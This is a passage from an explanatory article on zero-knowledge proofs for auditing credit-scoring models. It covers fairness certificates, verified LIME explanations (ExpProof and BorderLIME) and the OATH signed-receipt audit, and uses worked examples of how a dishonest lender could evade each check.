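PANDA can fail to certify a model that is robust, so a missing certificate doesn't show that the lender discriminated. The proof covers only the quantised calculation, and the researchers tested the effect of rounding but didn't prove a limit on it. The code they tested also leaves out the zero-knowledge part, so it isn't suitable for a lender that needs to keep its model secret. They expect adding that part to increase the proving time only modestly.

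#### What the distance means

The size of a certificate depends on the units. The toy lender measures income in tens of thousands. If it used thousands instead and adjusted the weight to match, the applicant's distance of 0.55 would become 0.99, even though neither she nor the model had changed. Someone other than the lender should therefore decide how much a difference in income counts compared with a year in the job.

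A small distance doesn't necessarily indicate discrimination either. Suppose the toy model ignores sex, and an applicant scores 19.8. The distance to an approval is only 0.06, because a slightly higher income would have been enough. An applicant who only wants to know whether sex affected the decision could ask for a simpler proof. The lender would run the committed model once for each sex, with everything else unchanged, and prove that the decisions were the same.

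A large distance can also hide indirect discrimination. If the lender refuses everyone from a district where most residents belong to a minority, changing an applicant's race but not their address won't change the decision.

Each certificate covers one applicant and others very similar to that applicant. Zhong and colleagues warn that a provider could present certificates selectively. A lender that publishes 500 good certificates hasn't shown how it treated the applicants whose certificates it left out.

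### When group and individual fairness disagree

Suppose the toy lender uses the same weights and pass mark of 20 for everyone, and 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women reach that mark. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the model is individually fair in that respect. But the approval gap is 0.12, so the model fails a group audit with a tolerance of 0.05.

Now suppose seven of the refused women scored between 19 and 20. If the lender lowers the pass mark for women to 19, it approves 55 of them, the gap falls to 0.05 and the model passes. But the lender refuses a man who scores 19.5 and approves a woman with the same income and years in the job, so he can't get a certificate of individual fairness for any distance.

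Both proofs would be valid because they prove different statements. Toreini et al. note that a model can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The auditor has to decide which definition the law or the audit's purpose requires before the lender makes a proof. Otherwise, the lender can choose whichever definition its model satisfies.

| Question | What to prove | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
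| Does the model approve two groups at similar rates? | Its predictions on an audit set | A fresh random sample that includes each person's group |
| Did the lender follow the required training procedure? | The training | An independent check on where the training data came from |
| How does a large network compare with a reference model of the same design? | A score based on the weights | Suitable public statistics and a fixed scale for the weights |
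| Would this applicant have got the same decision with a different sex or race? | The decisions around one applicant | An agreed measure of similarity |

Because an auditor can ask for more than one of these proofs, Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues extended proofs of group fairness to individual fairness. A lender could prove its approval gap once for each version of the model and produce an individual fairness certificate whenever an applicant contests a decision.

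All the proofs have to concern the same model, but the existing systems don't all use the same type of commitment. For example, FairZK uses a polynomial commitment called Brakedown, and PANDA uses one called Hyrax. A lender that combined the two systems would also have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights. Otherwise it could use one model to pass the group audit and another to issue the individual certificates.

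## Proving that an explanation was computed as declared

Refused applicants can't learn from a fairness certificate why the lender turned them down. Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored", and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this standard to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination. Without the standard, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and name an innocuous factor instead.

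Anyone who can see the toy lender's two weights can tell why it made a decision. A neural network's weights are much harder to interpret, so a lender uses a separate procedure to derive an explanation from the model's answers. The lender can then prove in zero knowledge that it ran this procedure on the committed model.

### How LIME explains a decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, is one of the most popular of these procedures. It approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one applicant with a simple linear model. Because it uses only the model's answers, it works with any type of model:

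1. It makes small random changes to the applicant's data to create many invented applicants, called sample points.
2. It runs the model on each sample point.
3. It gives each point a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the point's distance from the applicant and σ is a setting called the kernel width.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted answers. The fit includes a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets the least useful ones to zero. Statisticians call this method LASSO.
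5. It reports the features with the largest coefficients, ignoring their signs.

The kernel width determines how quickly a point's weight falls with distance. With a width of 1, a point at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a point at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. With a width of 3, the weights are 0.89 and 0.64.

The toy lender's refused applicant has an income of 4 and 3 years in the job, which gives a score of 18 against a pass mark of 20. Suppose LIME creates many sample points by varying both figures with a standard deviation of 1, weights them equally and leaves out the penalty. The model approves about 29% of the points, and the fitted coefficients are 0.28 for income and 0.19 for years in the job, so the explanation is that income mattered more.

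Those coefficients have the same 3-to-2 ratio as the secret weights, so an explanation can itself reveal part of the model. Yadav and colleagues guarantee only that their proof reveals nothing more about the weights than the decision and the explanation already do.

### What a provider can bend

A dishonest lender could run LIME on a different model or change the result afterwards. Even if it runs LIME correctly, it still has to choose the number of sample points, how to draw them, the kernel width, the penalty size and the number of features to report.

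The sampling is also random, so the lender can rerun the procedure until it gets an explanation it likes. If an awkward feature were missing from the reported list in 1 run out of 20, a lender that ran the procedure 100 times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one explanation without it.

An applicant with a single explanation can't detect any of this by looking for contradictions, and even an auditor with many explanations would struggle. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showing that such explanations are hard to audit through consistency checks.

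### The ExpProof protocol

ExpProof replaces these checks with a proof for each explanation. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number, r_p. The model's architecture is public. The LIME settings can be public too, or the lender can commit to them. For each application, the protocol then works as follows:

1. The applicant sends their data and a random number of their own, r_v.
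2. The lender adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key to the hash function Poseidon, which it applies to 1, 2, 3 and so on. It cuts the outputs into pieces, and each piece determines one random change to one feature.
3. The lender runs the committed model on the applicant's data and on every sample point, then fits the linear model.
4. It sends the applicant the decision, the largest coefficients and a single proof.

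The proof shows that the weights and r_p match their commitments, that the sample points came from the combined number, and that the committed model gave the stated decision and all the answers at the sample points. It also covers the distance weights, the fit and the selection of the largest coefficients. Since the same proof covers both the decision and the explanation, the lender can't use one model to decide and another to explain.

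The lender committed to r_p before it saw r_v, so it can't choose the sample. This only works if the applicant picks r_v. If the lender's website generated r_v, the lender could try one value after another until the explanation suited it. It could do the same more slowly by claiming technical faults and asking the applicant to apply again.

Circuits can't calculate an exponential directly, so ExpProof uses a look-up table of inputs and outputs. The lender proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table. A second table converts evenly spread random changes into ones that follow a bell curve (Gaussian sampling).

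### Checking the fit by its duality gap

To fit the linear model, the lender searches for the coefficients that minimise the prediction error plus the penalty. Repeating this search inside a circuit would be slow, so in ExpProof the lender searches outside the circuit and proves only that its result is close to the best possible.

The proof uses a second problem, the dual. Every permitted solution to the dual gives a lower limit on the quantity being minimised. The duality gap is the difference between the value the lender reached and this limit. If the gap is small, the lender's solution must be nearly optimal.

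Suppose there is only one coefficient, w, and the quantity to minimise is

½(w − 3)² + |w|.

For any number v between −1 and 1, |w| is at least v × w, so the quantity is at least ½(w − 3)² + vw. The minimum of this expression over w is 3v − ½v². When v = 1, this minimum is 2.5, so the original quantity is never below 2.5.

If the lender proposes w = 1.9, the quantity is 0.605 + 1.9 = 2.505. The gap is 0.005, so the quantity is within 0.005 of its optimum, and the circuit can confirm this without finding the best value, w = 2. If the lender proposed w = 0, the quantity would be 4.5 and the gap at least 2. A bad fit fails the check whatever v is, though a badly chosen v can make a good fit fail too.

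In ExpProof, the circuit calculates both values from the secret answers at the sample points and checks that the gap is at most a tolerance, ε. Because the circuit works on integers, rounding can make an honest lender's fit fail this check. The lender can then use numbers with more decimal places.

The choice of ε matters more than it may seem, because a tiny gap can allow a noticeable change in the coefficients. In the example, w can be anywhere from about 1.955 to 2.045 if ε is 0.001, the value the researchers used in their tests. Their sample points had a standard deviation of 0.2. With that spread, if the features vary independently and all points count equally, moving one coefficient by 0.22 can add as little as

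½ × 0.2² × 0.22² ≈ 0.001

to the quantity. When two features have similar coefficients, the lender may therefore be able to choose which one ranks first. Yadav and colleagues say that ε must be public and that, ideally, the applicant or a regulator should set it.

### Speed and fidelity

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets: Adult, an income dataset with 14 features, and two credit datasets with 20 and 23 features. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 sample points and reported five features.

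Proving a standard LIME explanation for the networks took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking a proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and no proof was larger than 13 kilobytes. At the average of 1.17 minutes per proof, a lender would need nearly four days on such a server to give 4,600 refused applicants a proof each.

When the researchers timed the parts separately for a two-layer network, checking the linear fit took 60 seconds and proving the model's answers took 42. With 40 layers, proving the answers took 319 seconds, while the times for the fit and the sampling hardly changed.

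They also measured fidelity, meaning how closely the linear explanation matches the model near the applicant. They drew 1,000 new points around each of 50 applicants and counted how often the explanation and the model gave the same output. They found no clear difference between Gaussian and uniform sampling, or between using the kernel and weighting all points equally. They recommend Gaussian sampling without the kernel, which reduces the computation the proof requires.

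The settings help explain why the kernel made so little difference. The researchers used the LIME software's default width, 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With Gaussian changes of 0.2 per feature, a typical sample point had a weight of about 0.93 in all three datasets, so the kernel weighted nearly all points alike. The kernel could matter much more with a wider sample.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. If LIME perturbed the toy applicant's data with a standard deviation of 0.2, the model would approve only about 0.3% of the sample points. A linear model that refused everybody would match the real one at about 99.7% of the points, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. With 300 points, there is a 43% chance that the model refuses them all, which makes every coefficient in the explanation zero.

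#### BorderLIME

Yadav and colleagues address this problem with a variant called BorderLIME. It starts from the applicant and moves in several random directions, one small step at a time, until the decision changes. It then runs LIME around the nearest point it found this way instead of around the applicant. For the toy applicant, the closest point where the decision changes is 0.55 away.

If the steps are too long, the search can jump over a change of decision. The researchers therefore tie the step length to the stability radius, a distance around any applicant within which the model's decision never changes. A lender could calculate this radius in advance with a method such as FairProof. In their tests, the researchers chose the step length by trial and error.

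| Model and procedure | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, standard LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The figures are for Gaussian sampling without the kernel. BorderLIME takes about four times as long to prove because the proof also has to cover the model's outputs along the search path.

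BorderLIME's explanations were as faithful as standard LIME's, and sometimes more so. The sampling method mattered more here. On two datasets, uniform sampling needed three times as many points to match Gaussian sampling.

BorderLIME describes how the model behaves near an invented applicant. If the search covers only a few directions, the invented applicant may be far from the real one, and different features may matter there.

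### What a valid proof certifies

An ExpProof certificate shows that the lender ran the declared procedure, with the declared settings, on the same committed model that made the decision. It does not show that the explanation is faithful. LIME's linear approximation may fit the model poorly, and the features with the largest coefficients may not be the principal reasons in the legal sense.

#### Models trained to give innocuous explanations

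Yadav and colleagues assume that the lender trained its model honestly, and concede that ExpProof can't protect applicants otherwise. A dishonest lender could add a term to the training objective that rewards innocuous explanations. The resulting model would make biased decisions while its LIME explanations look innocuous, and all the proofs about it would still be valid.

They suggest a proof of training as the remedy. If the declared training procedure contained no such term, the lender couldn't have used one. But a proof of training doesn't rule out forged data. Luck and colleagues didn't test their forgeries on explanations, so it isn't clear how easily a lender could manipulate LIME this way.

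#### Models that recognise the sample points

In 2020, Slack and colleagues published an attack on LIME and another explanation method, SHAP. The sample points these methods invent often look different from real people, so a lender can train a model to detect the difference and discriminate only against real applicants. The lender needs only one model for this, so a commitment doesn't prevent it.

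Suppose the toy lender codes men as 0 and women as 1, and its model deducts 5 points if the code is within 0.01 of 1. A neural network can produce such a narrow spike with a few units. The lender approves a man with an income of 4 and 4 years in the job, who scores 20, but refuses a woman with the same figures, who scores 15.

ExpProof's circuit randomly changes every feature, including sex, so the sample points around her have sex codes such as 0.87 or 1.12. With a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 4% of them get the deduction. The others score around 20, so the model approves roughly half of them, depending on income and years in the job. Sex gets a coefficient close to zero because the deduction affects codes just above and just below 1 equally. The woman receives a valid proof of an explanation that names income and years in the job, although the lender refused her because of her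 sex.

LIME could instead draw only the real codes, 0 and 1. That would defeat this crude version, but a model might still detect other unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Testing the model on realistic people is a better defence. The simple proof that compares the model's decisions for the same applicant as a man and as a woman would expose the deduction, and a parity audit on a fresh sample of real applicants would count the women the lender refused.

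#### Who chooses the settings

ExpProof also assumes that someone has set LIME's parameters honestly. Publishing them stops the lender from changing them for particular applicants. But the lender could try hundreds of combinations on past applicants and then publish the one that gives the most innocuous explanations.

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with a low income and approves everyone with a high one, but in between it approves only people from district 1. An applicant from district 0 earns 90,000, and the model refuses the application because of the district. LIME uses eight sample points, one from each district at incomes of 10,000, 70,000, 110,000 and 170,000. The model refuses both points at 10,000, approves both at 170,000, and approves only the district 1 point at 70,000 and at 110,000.

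The following coefficients come from a fit without the penalty, with income measured in hundreds of thousands:

| Kernel width | Coefficient for income | Coefficient for district | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.98 | District |
| No kernel | 0.59 | 0.50 | Income |

Both calculations are correct. With the narrow kernel, the explanation describes people with incomes close to the applicant's, for whom only the district matters. Without the kernel, LIME gives equal weight to people with very different incomes. A lender that reported only the main reason could then leave out the district. It could also change the ranking by measuring income in different units.

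The auditor should therefore choose the settings, including the units and the number of features to report. It should announce them, like the audit data, only after the lender has committed to its model. This is hard to keep doing, because once the settings are public, the lender can train its next model with them in mind.

### Other kinds of explanation

The most direct later counterpart to ExpProof is *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026), which deals with images. It considers landowners who receive carbon credits for keeping land planted. A small neural network compares a new satellite image with an earlier one to check that the vegetation hasn't shrunk. If a landowner disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced the network.

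Score-CAM, the method behind the heat map, takes patterns from one of the network's inner layers and uses each as a mask over the image. The more the masked image raises the network's similarity score, the more that pattern counts in the heat map. The provider proves the network's answers for the masked images and the calculation that combines them. It extracts the patterns outside the proof and publishes a hash of them. The hash fixes which patterns the provider used but doesn't prove that the network produced them.

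Esposito and colleagues tested this on a network with only 463 parameters and three patterns. The heat map took about 4 seconds to compute. Proving the network's answers took 169 seconds, and combining those proofs into one took another 7,950 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The key for the combined proof was 35 gigabytes. Checking everything took about half a second.

They calculated that the proof would save computing time only if there were at least about 2,250 jurors, since each juror could otherwise produce the heat map in 4 seconds. That comparison assumes the jurors can run the model. If the provider keeps the model secret, they can't, so the proof is useful even when it saves no time.

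The example also shows that a valid explanation can accompany a wrong answer. The second test image had fewer plants than the first, but the small network scored the pair's similarity at 0.604, above the threshold of 0.5. A proof of the heat map would show the jury how the network reached this result, but the jurors would have to notice the missing plants themselves.

#### SHAP values

SHAP divides responsibility for a decision among the features. Suppose the toy lender compares its refused applicant, who has an income of 4 and 3 years in the job, with a typical client who has an income of 5 and 4 years. The typical client scores 23. Changing only the income to 4 reduces the score to 20, and changing only the years to 3 reduces it to 21. The lender would approve either score and refuses only when both features change. Whichever change comes second causes the refusal, so averaging over both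 orders makes each feature half responsible.

The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The 14 features of the Adult dataset have 16,384 combinations, and 23 features have more than 8 million. A proof that checked the committed model's output for every combination would be far larger than one for LIME's 300 sample points.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) describes how to calculate upper and lower bounds on a neural network's exact SHAP values and tighten them as far as necessary. It isn't a zero-knowledge system, but a lender might one day prove such bounds instead of the values themselves, much as ExpProof checks the linear fit through a lower bound. *XorSHAP* calculates SHAP values for decision trees when some or all of the input data is private.

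*ZK-Value* (2026) and ZK-DaVal (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use the same mathematics to let someone prove in zero knowledge how much particular training data contributed to a model. This can help a buyer and a seller agree on a price for a dataset, but an applicant can't use it to learn which of their features led to a refusal.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) covers contributions from training data and from parts of the model. An outsider can check the results by retraining the model several times, and the number of retrainings needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The lender's applicants couldn't use this method because they don't have the data to retrain the model.

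#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the decision. The toy lender could tell its refused applicant that one more year in the job would have been enough, since that raises the score from 18 to 20. To prove this, the lender needs only two proofs of inference against the same commitment, one for the real application and one for the altered version. This method doesn't use a linear approximation, so the lender has no kernel width to manipulate.

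The lender can still choose which counterfactual to give. An income of 5 would also have led to approval, and if the model used the applicant's district, a different address might have too. The lender could hide the district's role by mentioning only the extra year. To prove that no smaller change would have worked, the lender would have to cover every possible applicant within that distance, which requires a search like FairProof's. The proof also applies only to the committed model, so an applicant who returns a year later may face a new model with different requirements.

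## Tying each live decision to the certified model

A fairness certificate helps applicants only if the certified model decides their applications. The lender can prove to each applicant that the certified model made the decision, at the time it is made, or it can keep signed records of its decisions and let the auditor check a random sample later.

### A proof with every decision

In the first method, the applicant receives a decision and a proof of inference. The applicant, or software acting for them, then has to do three things:

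1. Take the commitment from the public record and check that the auditor's entry is still current.
2. Check that the public statement contains the applicant's own data and the decision they received.
3. Check the proof, using software that doesn't come from the lender.

The second step is easy to overlook. An applicant with an income of 5 and 3 years in the job scores 21 with the toy lender and should get the loan. If the lender entered an income of 4 instead, the score would be 18, and the lender could send a valid proof of a refusal based on the wrong income.

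The method can deter cheating even if few people check. Suppose 1% of applicants check their proofs, and the lender, which can't tell which ones will, uses another model for 500 people. The chance that none of the 500 checks is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But only applicants who check know that the certified model made their own decisions.

The disadvantage is that the lender must compute a new proof for every decision, and each proof can take minutes for a large neural network.

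### Signed records and a later audit

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a method for checking group fairness that takes less computation. A later version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025 as *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*. With OATH, the applicant gets a signed receipt instead of a proof and sends a hash of the receipt to the auditor. The lender provides its proofs later, and only to the auditor.

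#### Certification

The lender can train its model any way it likes, as long as the model produces a score. It then chooses a pass mark for each group so that the approval gap on a calibration dataset is within the tolerance. It commits to the model, the pass marks and the data, and proves the gap in zero knowledge. The lender searches for suitable pass marks outside the circuit, which only runs the model on the data and counts the approvals.

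Separate pass marks may be illegal. In the United States, for example, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from considering an applicant's sex. OATH also works with a single pass mark for everyone, but the lender's model must then meet the tolerance without this adjustment.

The lender normally supplies the calibration data and could forge it. Franzese and colleagues rely on the later audit to catch this, because that audit measures the gap among real clients. Luck and colleagues therefore count OATH among the schemes that withstand data forging. Two members of that group, Carter Luck and Olive Franzese-McLaughlin, helped design OATH.

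#### Signed queries

Each application then follows these steps:

1. The applicant and the lender toss coins together to produce a random string, r.
2. The applicant sends their data, q, along with a digital signature on q and r.
3. The lender checks the signature, runs the model and returns its decision, o, with its own signature on q, r and o.
4. The applicant checks the lender's signature, keeps it, and sends the auditor a hash of q, r and o.

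The hash reveals nothing about the application, provided r is long and secret. The string also supplies any random numbers the model needs, so the lender can't redraw them. The auditor doesn't have to be online, because applicants can post their hashes to a web server.

#### The audit

At the end of the period, perhaps a year, the lender commits to its records of all the decisions. It proves in zero knowledge that the approval gap across all of them is within the tolerance. Since the lender could have falsified the records, the auditor then selects ν of them at random from each group. For each selected record, the lender has to prove two things:

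- Correctness: the committed model gives the decision o for the data q and the string r.
- Consistency: the hash of the record is the one the applicant sent to the auditor.

Suppose the lender used a different model to refuse a woman whom the certified model would have approved. The record fails the correctness check if the lender records the refusal, and the consistency check if it records an approval.

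This is a form of cut-and-choose, a technique in which one side commits to many items and the other randomly chooses which to check. The auditor sends the lender a randomly shuffled list of numbers for each group. The circuit assigns the numbers to the records in order and selects the records with the ν lowest numbers. The lender has already committed to the records, so it can't improve the selected ones.

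The auditor learns how many people are in each group and which hashes belong to the sample, but doesn't see the applications. An auditor who already knew the group of everyone else in the sample could work out the last person's group. Franzese and colleagues describe a variant that prevents this by hiding the selection, but requires some extra computation.

An audit before deployment can only estimate the gap from a sample of people. OATH counts every recorded decision, so if the records are genuine, its figure for that period is exact. But because the audit comes after the decisions, a lender may have been refusing people unfairly for a year before the audit exposes it.

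### How signatures settle who is at fault

If a record fails the consistency check, either the lender changed the record or the applicant sent the wrong hash, perhaps to get back at the lender for a refusal. The auditor can use the signatures to find out which happened.

Suppose the lender refused a woman and later recorded an approval. She shows the auditor her data, the random string and the refusal, all covered by the lender's signature. They match her hash, so the lender is at fault. If the lender had approved her but she had sent the hash of a refusal, she would have no signed refusal to show. If the lender had changed her income in its records, it couldn't produce her signature on the changed figure.

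Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* that settling a dispute requires the applicant to reveal their application to the auditor. The auditor also has to be able to reach the applicant, who must have kept the lender's signature.

The auditor needs a rule for people who don't respond. If unanswered cases counted in the lender's favour, the lender could falsify the records of people who had moved away. If they counted against the lender, a few hostile applicants could make an honest lender fail the audit.

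### The chance of catching a dishonest lender

Let ε be the difference between the gap the lender shows the auditor and the gap that honest decisions and records would have produced. Franzese and colleagues prove that the audit catches the lender with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

Changing one decision in a group of n people changes that group's approval rate by 1/n. To shift the gap between two groups' approval rates by ε, the lender has to falsify shares of their decisions that add up to at least ε, so at least ε/2 of the decisions in one group are false. Each record the auditor draws from that group is genuine with probability at most 1 − ε/2, and all ν records are genuine with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν.

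To make a gap of 0.12 look like 0.05, for example, the lender has to shift it by 0.07. With only 100 records from each group, the auditor would catch this at least 97% of the time. Smaller shifts require larger samples. The table shows the greatest chance that the lender escapes, according to the formula:

| Shift in the gap | 1,000 records per group | 3,800 records per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 1 in 190 million (about 5 × 10⁻⁹) |
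| 0.005 | 8% | 1 in 13,500 |
| 0.0025 | 29% | 0.9% |

Franzese and colleagues tested with 3,800 records per group, or 7,600 in all. One passage in their 2024 paper gives the figure of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 records per group, but the formula gives 0.7% for that size.

The required sample doesn't grow with the number of decisions, so 7,600 checks give the same protection for a hundred thousand decisions as for ten million. The formula also overstates the lender's chance of altering decisions undetected, because it counts the sample from only one group. Counting both groups puts the chance of shifting the gap by 0.01 undetected at no more than about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 records per group.

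#### Changing an applicant's group

The formula underestimates the effect of a lender changing people's groups in its records. The 2024 proof treats this like changing a decision, which is roughly right if the groups are the same size but can be badly wrong if they aren't.

Suppose a lender makes a million decisions, 5,000 of them about members of a minority. It approves 60% of majority applicants and 48% of minority applicants. It then relabels 1,000 refused minority applicants as members of the majority. The minority now appears to have 2,400 approvals out of 4,000, or 60%, so the 12-point gap almost disappears.

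The 1,000 false records are now among 996,000 majority records. A sample of 3,800 of those records would miss all the false ones about 2% of the time. For a shift of 0.12, the formula puts the chance of escaping detection far below one in a billion.

The auditor can prevent this by checking the group listed on every record against a commitment from the applicant. In the published version, as Rathi and colleagues describe it, clients commit to their protected attributes and the audit checks those values. Checking only the sampled records would not be enough to prevent it.

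### Time per query and per audit

Franzese and colleagues tested OATH with logistic regression on five datasets, simulating all the parties on one laptop. Certification took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending mainly on dataset size. Answering a client's query took at most about 0.25 seconds, mostly spent exchanging messages, so a larger model would add little beyond its own running time.

The audit took about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) with 7,600 checks. Most of that time went to the consistency checks, which convert ordinary hashes into the privately authenticated values the proof system uses. With a small neural network, the audit took up to about 7,400 seconds.

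For larger networks, the researchers estimated the computing time from the speed of the Mystique framework. For an image classifier with 42.5 million weights, giving each of a million clients a proof would take about 17 years. OATH would take about 115 days. More than half of those days would go to certification, which the lender repeats only when it changes the model.

The saving is smaller when there are fewer decisions. A lender with 4,000 male and 4,000 female applicants a year would have to prove 7,600 of its 8,000 decisions, so it might as well prove them all. If a group has fewer than 3,800 members, the auditor can check every record in it and would find any that had been falsified.

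### What the audit assumes about clients

The detection formula applies only if applicants behave in certain ways.

#### They send their hashes

Without a hash from the applicant, the auditor can't compare the lender's record with what the applicant received, so the audit has to leave that decision out. These omissions can distort the result if some applicants are less likely to take part than others.

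Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, and everyone sends a hash except half of the refused women. The audit then counts 48 approvals among 74 women, or about 65%, so women appear to be just under 5 percentage points ahead of men. The lender passes with a tolerance of 5 points, although men are actually 12 points ahead.

The lender could cause this deliberately if its own app sent the hashes, so the software should come from someone else and send the hash automatically with every decision.

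#### They are real and independent

OATH assumes that another system has confirmed every client's identity. Otherwise, the lender could invent clients. In the same example, 16 fictitious women with excellent finances would raise the women's approval rate from 48% to 55%, and the lender would pass. Every record would satisfy both checks, because the committed model approves such applicants. As with signed training records, an independent body has to issue the keys, one to each person.

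Franzese and colleagues also assume that the lender, the auditor and the clients don't collude, and argue that severe legal penalties make this reasonable. But the penalties they mention concern collusion between companies and regulators, and may do less to stop a lender from paying refused applicants to sign false records. The lender would have to pay many people to change the gap noticeably, and any of them could report it.

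Collusion between the lender and the auditor would be more serious. OATH's proofs convince only the auditor who holds the secret keys, so applicants have to trust the auditor's report. With publicly verifiable proofs of inference, each applicant can check the lender's decision on their application.

#### They give accurate data

An applicant can overstate their income, and the circuit will accept the signed figure. Franzese and colleagues leave this problem to other safeguards, such as the penalties for lying on a loan application.

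The lender often adds its own information, such as a credit bureau report. The applicant has to see and sign this too, since q must contain everything the model uses. If the applicant can't tell whether the report is accurate, the bureau could sign it instead. Systems that attach a proof to every decision also need signed inputs.

#### The lender knows their group

The circuit can't count approvals by sex or race unless each record includes that information. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking for it, although mortgages are an important exception. A lender that isn't allowed to ask would need a change in the law or a way for applicants to disclose their sex or race only to the audit.

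OATH's basic version handles only two groups and two possible decisions. Rathi and colleagues extended the parity check to models with more than two outcomes, such as approval, refusal and a request for more information. That part of the proof takes time proportional to the number of outcomes.

### Decisions outside the protocol

OATH covers only the decisions for which the lender and the applicant exchanged signatures. If the lender sends people from certain districts to a branch office and decides their applications there with another model, those decisions don't appear in the audit. The lender could also give some applicants a decision with a faulty signature and blame a technical problem. The applicants' software would then stop without sending a hash.

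Staff who can overrule the model create a similar problem, because the applicant may receive a signed approval and then a letter refusing the loan. To prevent this, the signed decision has to be the final one.

An applicant who gets a decision without a proof or a signed receipt can complain, but only if they know they should have received one. A regulator could declare refusals invalid without one. It could also compare the number of hashes with the number of applications in other records. Many American mortgage lenders, for example, already have to report each application, including the ones they refuse. For other loans, the auditor could send test applicants to different branches and check whether they all get receipts.

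### One wronged applicant

The sample protects the approval rates of groups, but a lender can cheat one person without noticeably changing those rates. If 500,000 women apply and the auditor checks 3,800 of their records, each woman has a 0.76% chance of being in the sample, so a lender that used another model to refuse one woman would escape detection more than 99% of the time. If it did this to 100 women, it would still have a 47% chance of escaping detection, and the approval gap would change by only 0.0002.

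Rathi and colleagues added two individual-level tests. The earlier check compares the decisions an applicant would get as a man and as a woman, and the first new test does this for everyone in the records. The auditor learns only whether the lender passed, not who was affected if it failed. The test also doubles the number of records, and the auditor still checks only a sample of them against the model.

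The second test checks individual fairness between every pair of applicants. For a million applicants, the circuit would have to compare about 500 billion pairs. Almost any useful model would also fail, because a single pair of very similar applicants with different outcomes is enough to fail the whole audit. Among a million applicants, some such pairs will fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, such as one person who scores 19.99 and another who scores 20.01.

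A wronged applicant would get more from a right to demand a proof. South and colleagues describe a challenge in which a user who has received a result presents the input and output, and the provider has to prove that the committed model produces that output from that input. A lender using this scheme would need to generate proofs only for contested decisions.

OATH's receipts would make such challenges easier to enforce. The lender's signature gives the applicant evidence of the decision and the data behind it, in case the lender later denies having made that decision. The lender would have to keep each retired model for as long as applicants could challenge its decisions, since it can't make the proof without the weights.

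South and colleagues require the outputs to match only within an accuracy bound. For loan decisions, somebody has to decide in advance how to treat scores so close to the pass mark that rounding could reverse the result. Either the lender or the auditor would bear the extra cost. If the lender could pass it on to applicants as a fee, many of those it had refused might be unable to afford a challenge.

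## What the proofs cost as models grow

Whether a lender can practically produce a proof with every decision depends largely on the size of its model. Scaramuzza and colleagues timed the EZKL toolkit on two small models, using a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. Generating a proof took 0.61 seconds for a logistic regression model with 110 weights and 0.74 seconds for a neural network with 7,800 weights, trained on German credit data. Checking either proof took about 0.15 seconds.

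The network can score an applicant in under 7 millionths of a second, so proving the score took about 100,000 times as long as calculating it. But much of the proving time doesn't depend on the model's size. The network has about 70 times as many weights as the regression model, yet its proof took only about a fifth longer.

### Integers that wrap around

AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems work with integers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. In systems based on elliptic curves, the prime is about 256 bits long (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), so a single multiplication takes many smaller ones. Newer systems use primes of 31 to 64 bits, which suit ordinary hardware better.

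A small prime also creates a risk that large results will wrap around to smaller numbers. Suppose the toy lender's proof system worked modulo 101. An applicant with an income of 35 and 7 years in the job scores 119, but 119 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 101, so the lender could prove a refusal. The lender therefore also has to prove that no intermediate result is large enough to wrap around.

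*Sable*, a proof system for language models (Solberg, 2026), uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers, which is normal in such a model, can already reach a quarter of that.

### Functions that need tables

Additions and multiplications can't directly express functions such as the sigmoid, or the softmax that language models use to turn scores into shares adding up to 1. The prover uses look-up tables for these functions, as in ExpProof.

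LogUp, a common way to prove that every input–output pair used is in the table, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the pairs in the table have the labels 2, 5 and 9, and the lender looked up 5 twice and 9 once. It commits to the counts 0, 2 and 1 and then receives a random number, say 10. The look-ups give

1/(10 − 5) + 1/(10 − 5) + 1/(10 − 9) = 1.4,

and the table with its counts gives 0/8 + 2/5 + 1/1 = 1.4. If the lender had replaced one of the 5s with a false pair labelled 6, the first sum would be 1.45. Hardly any random number would make the two sums agree.

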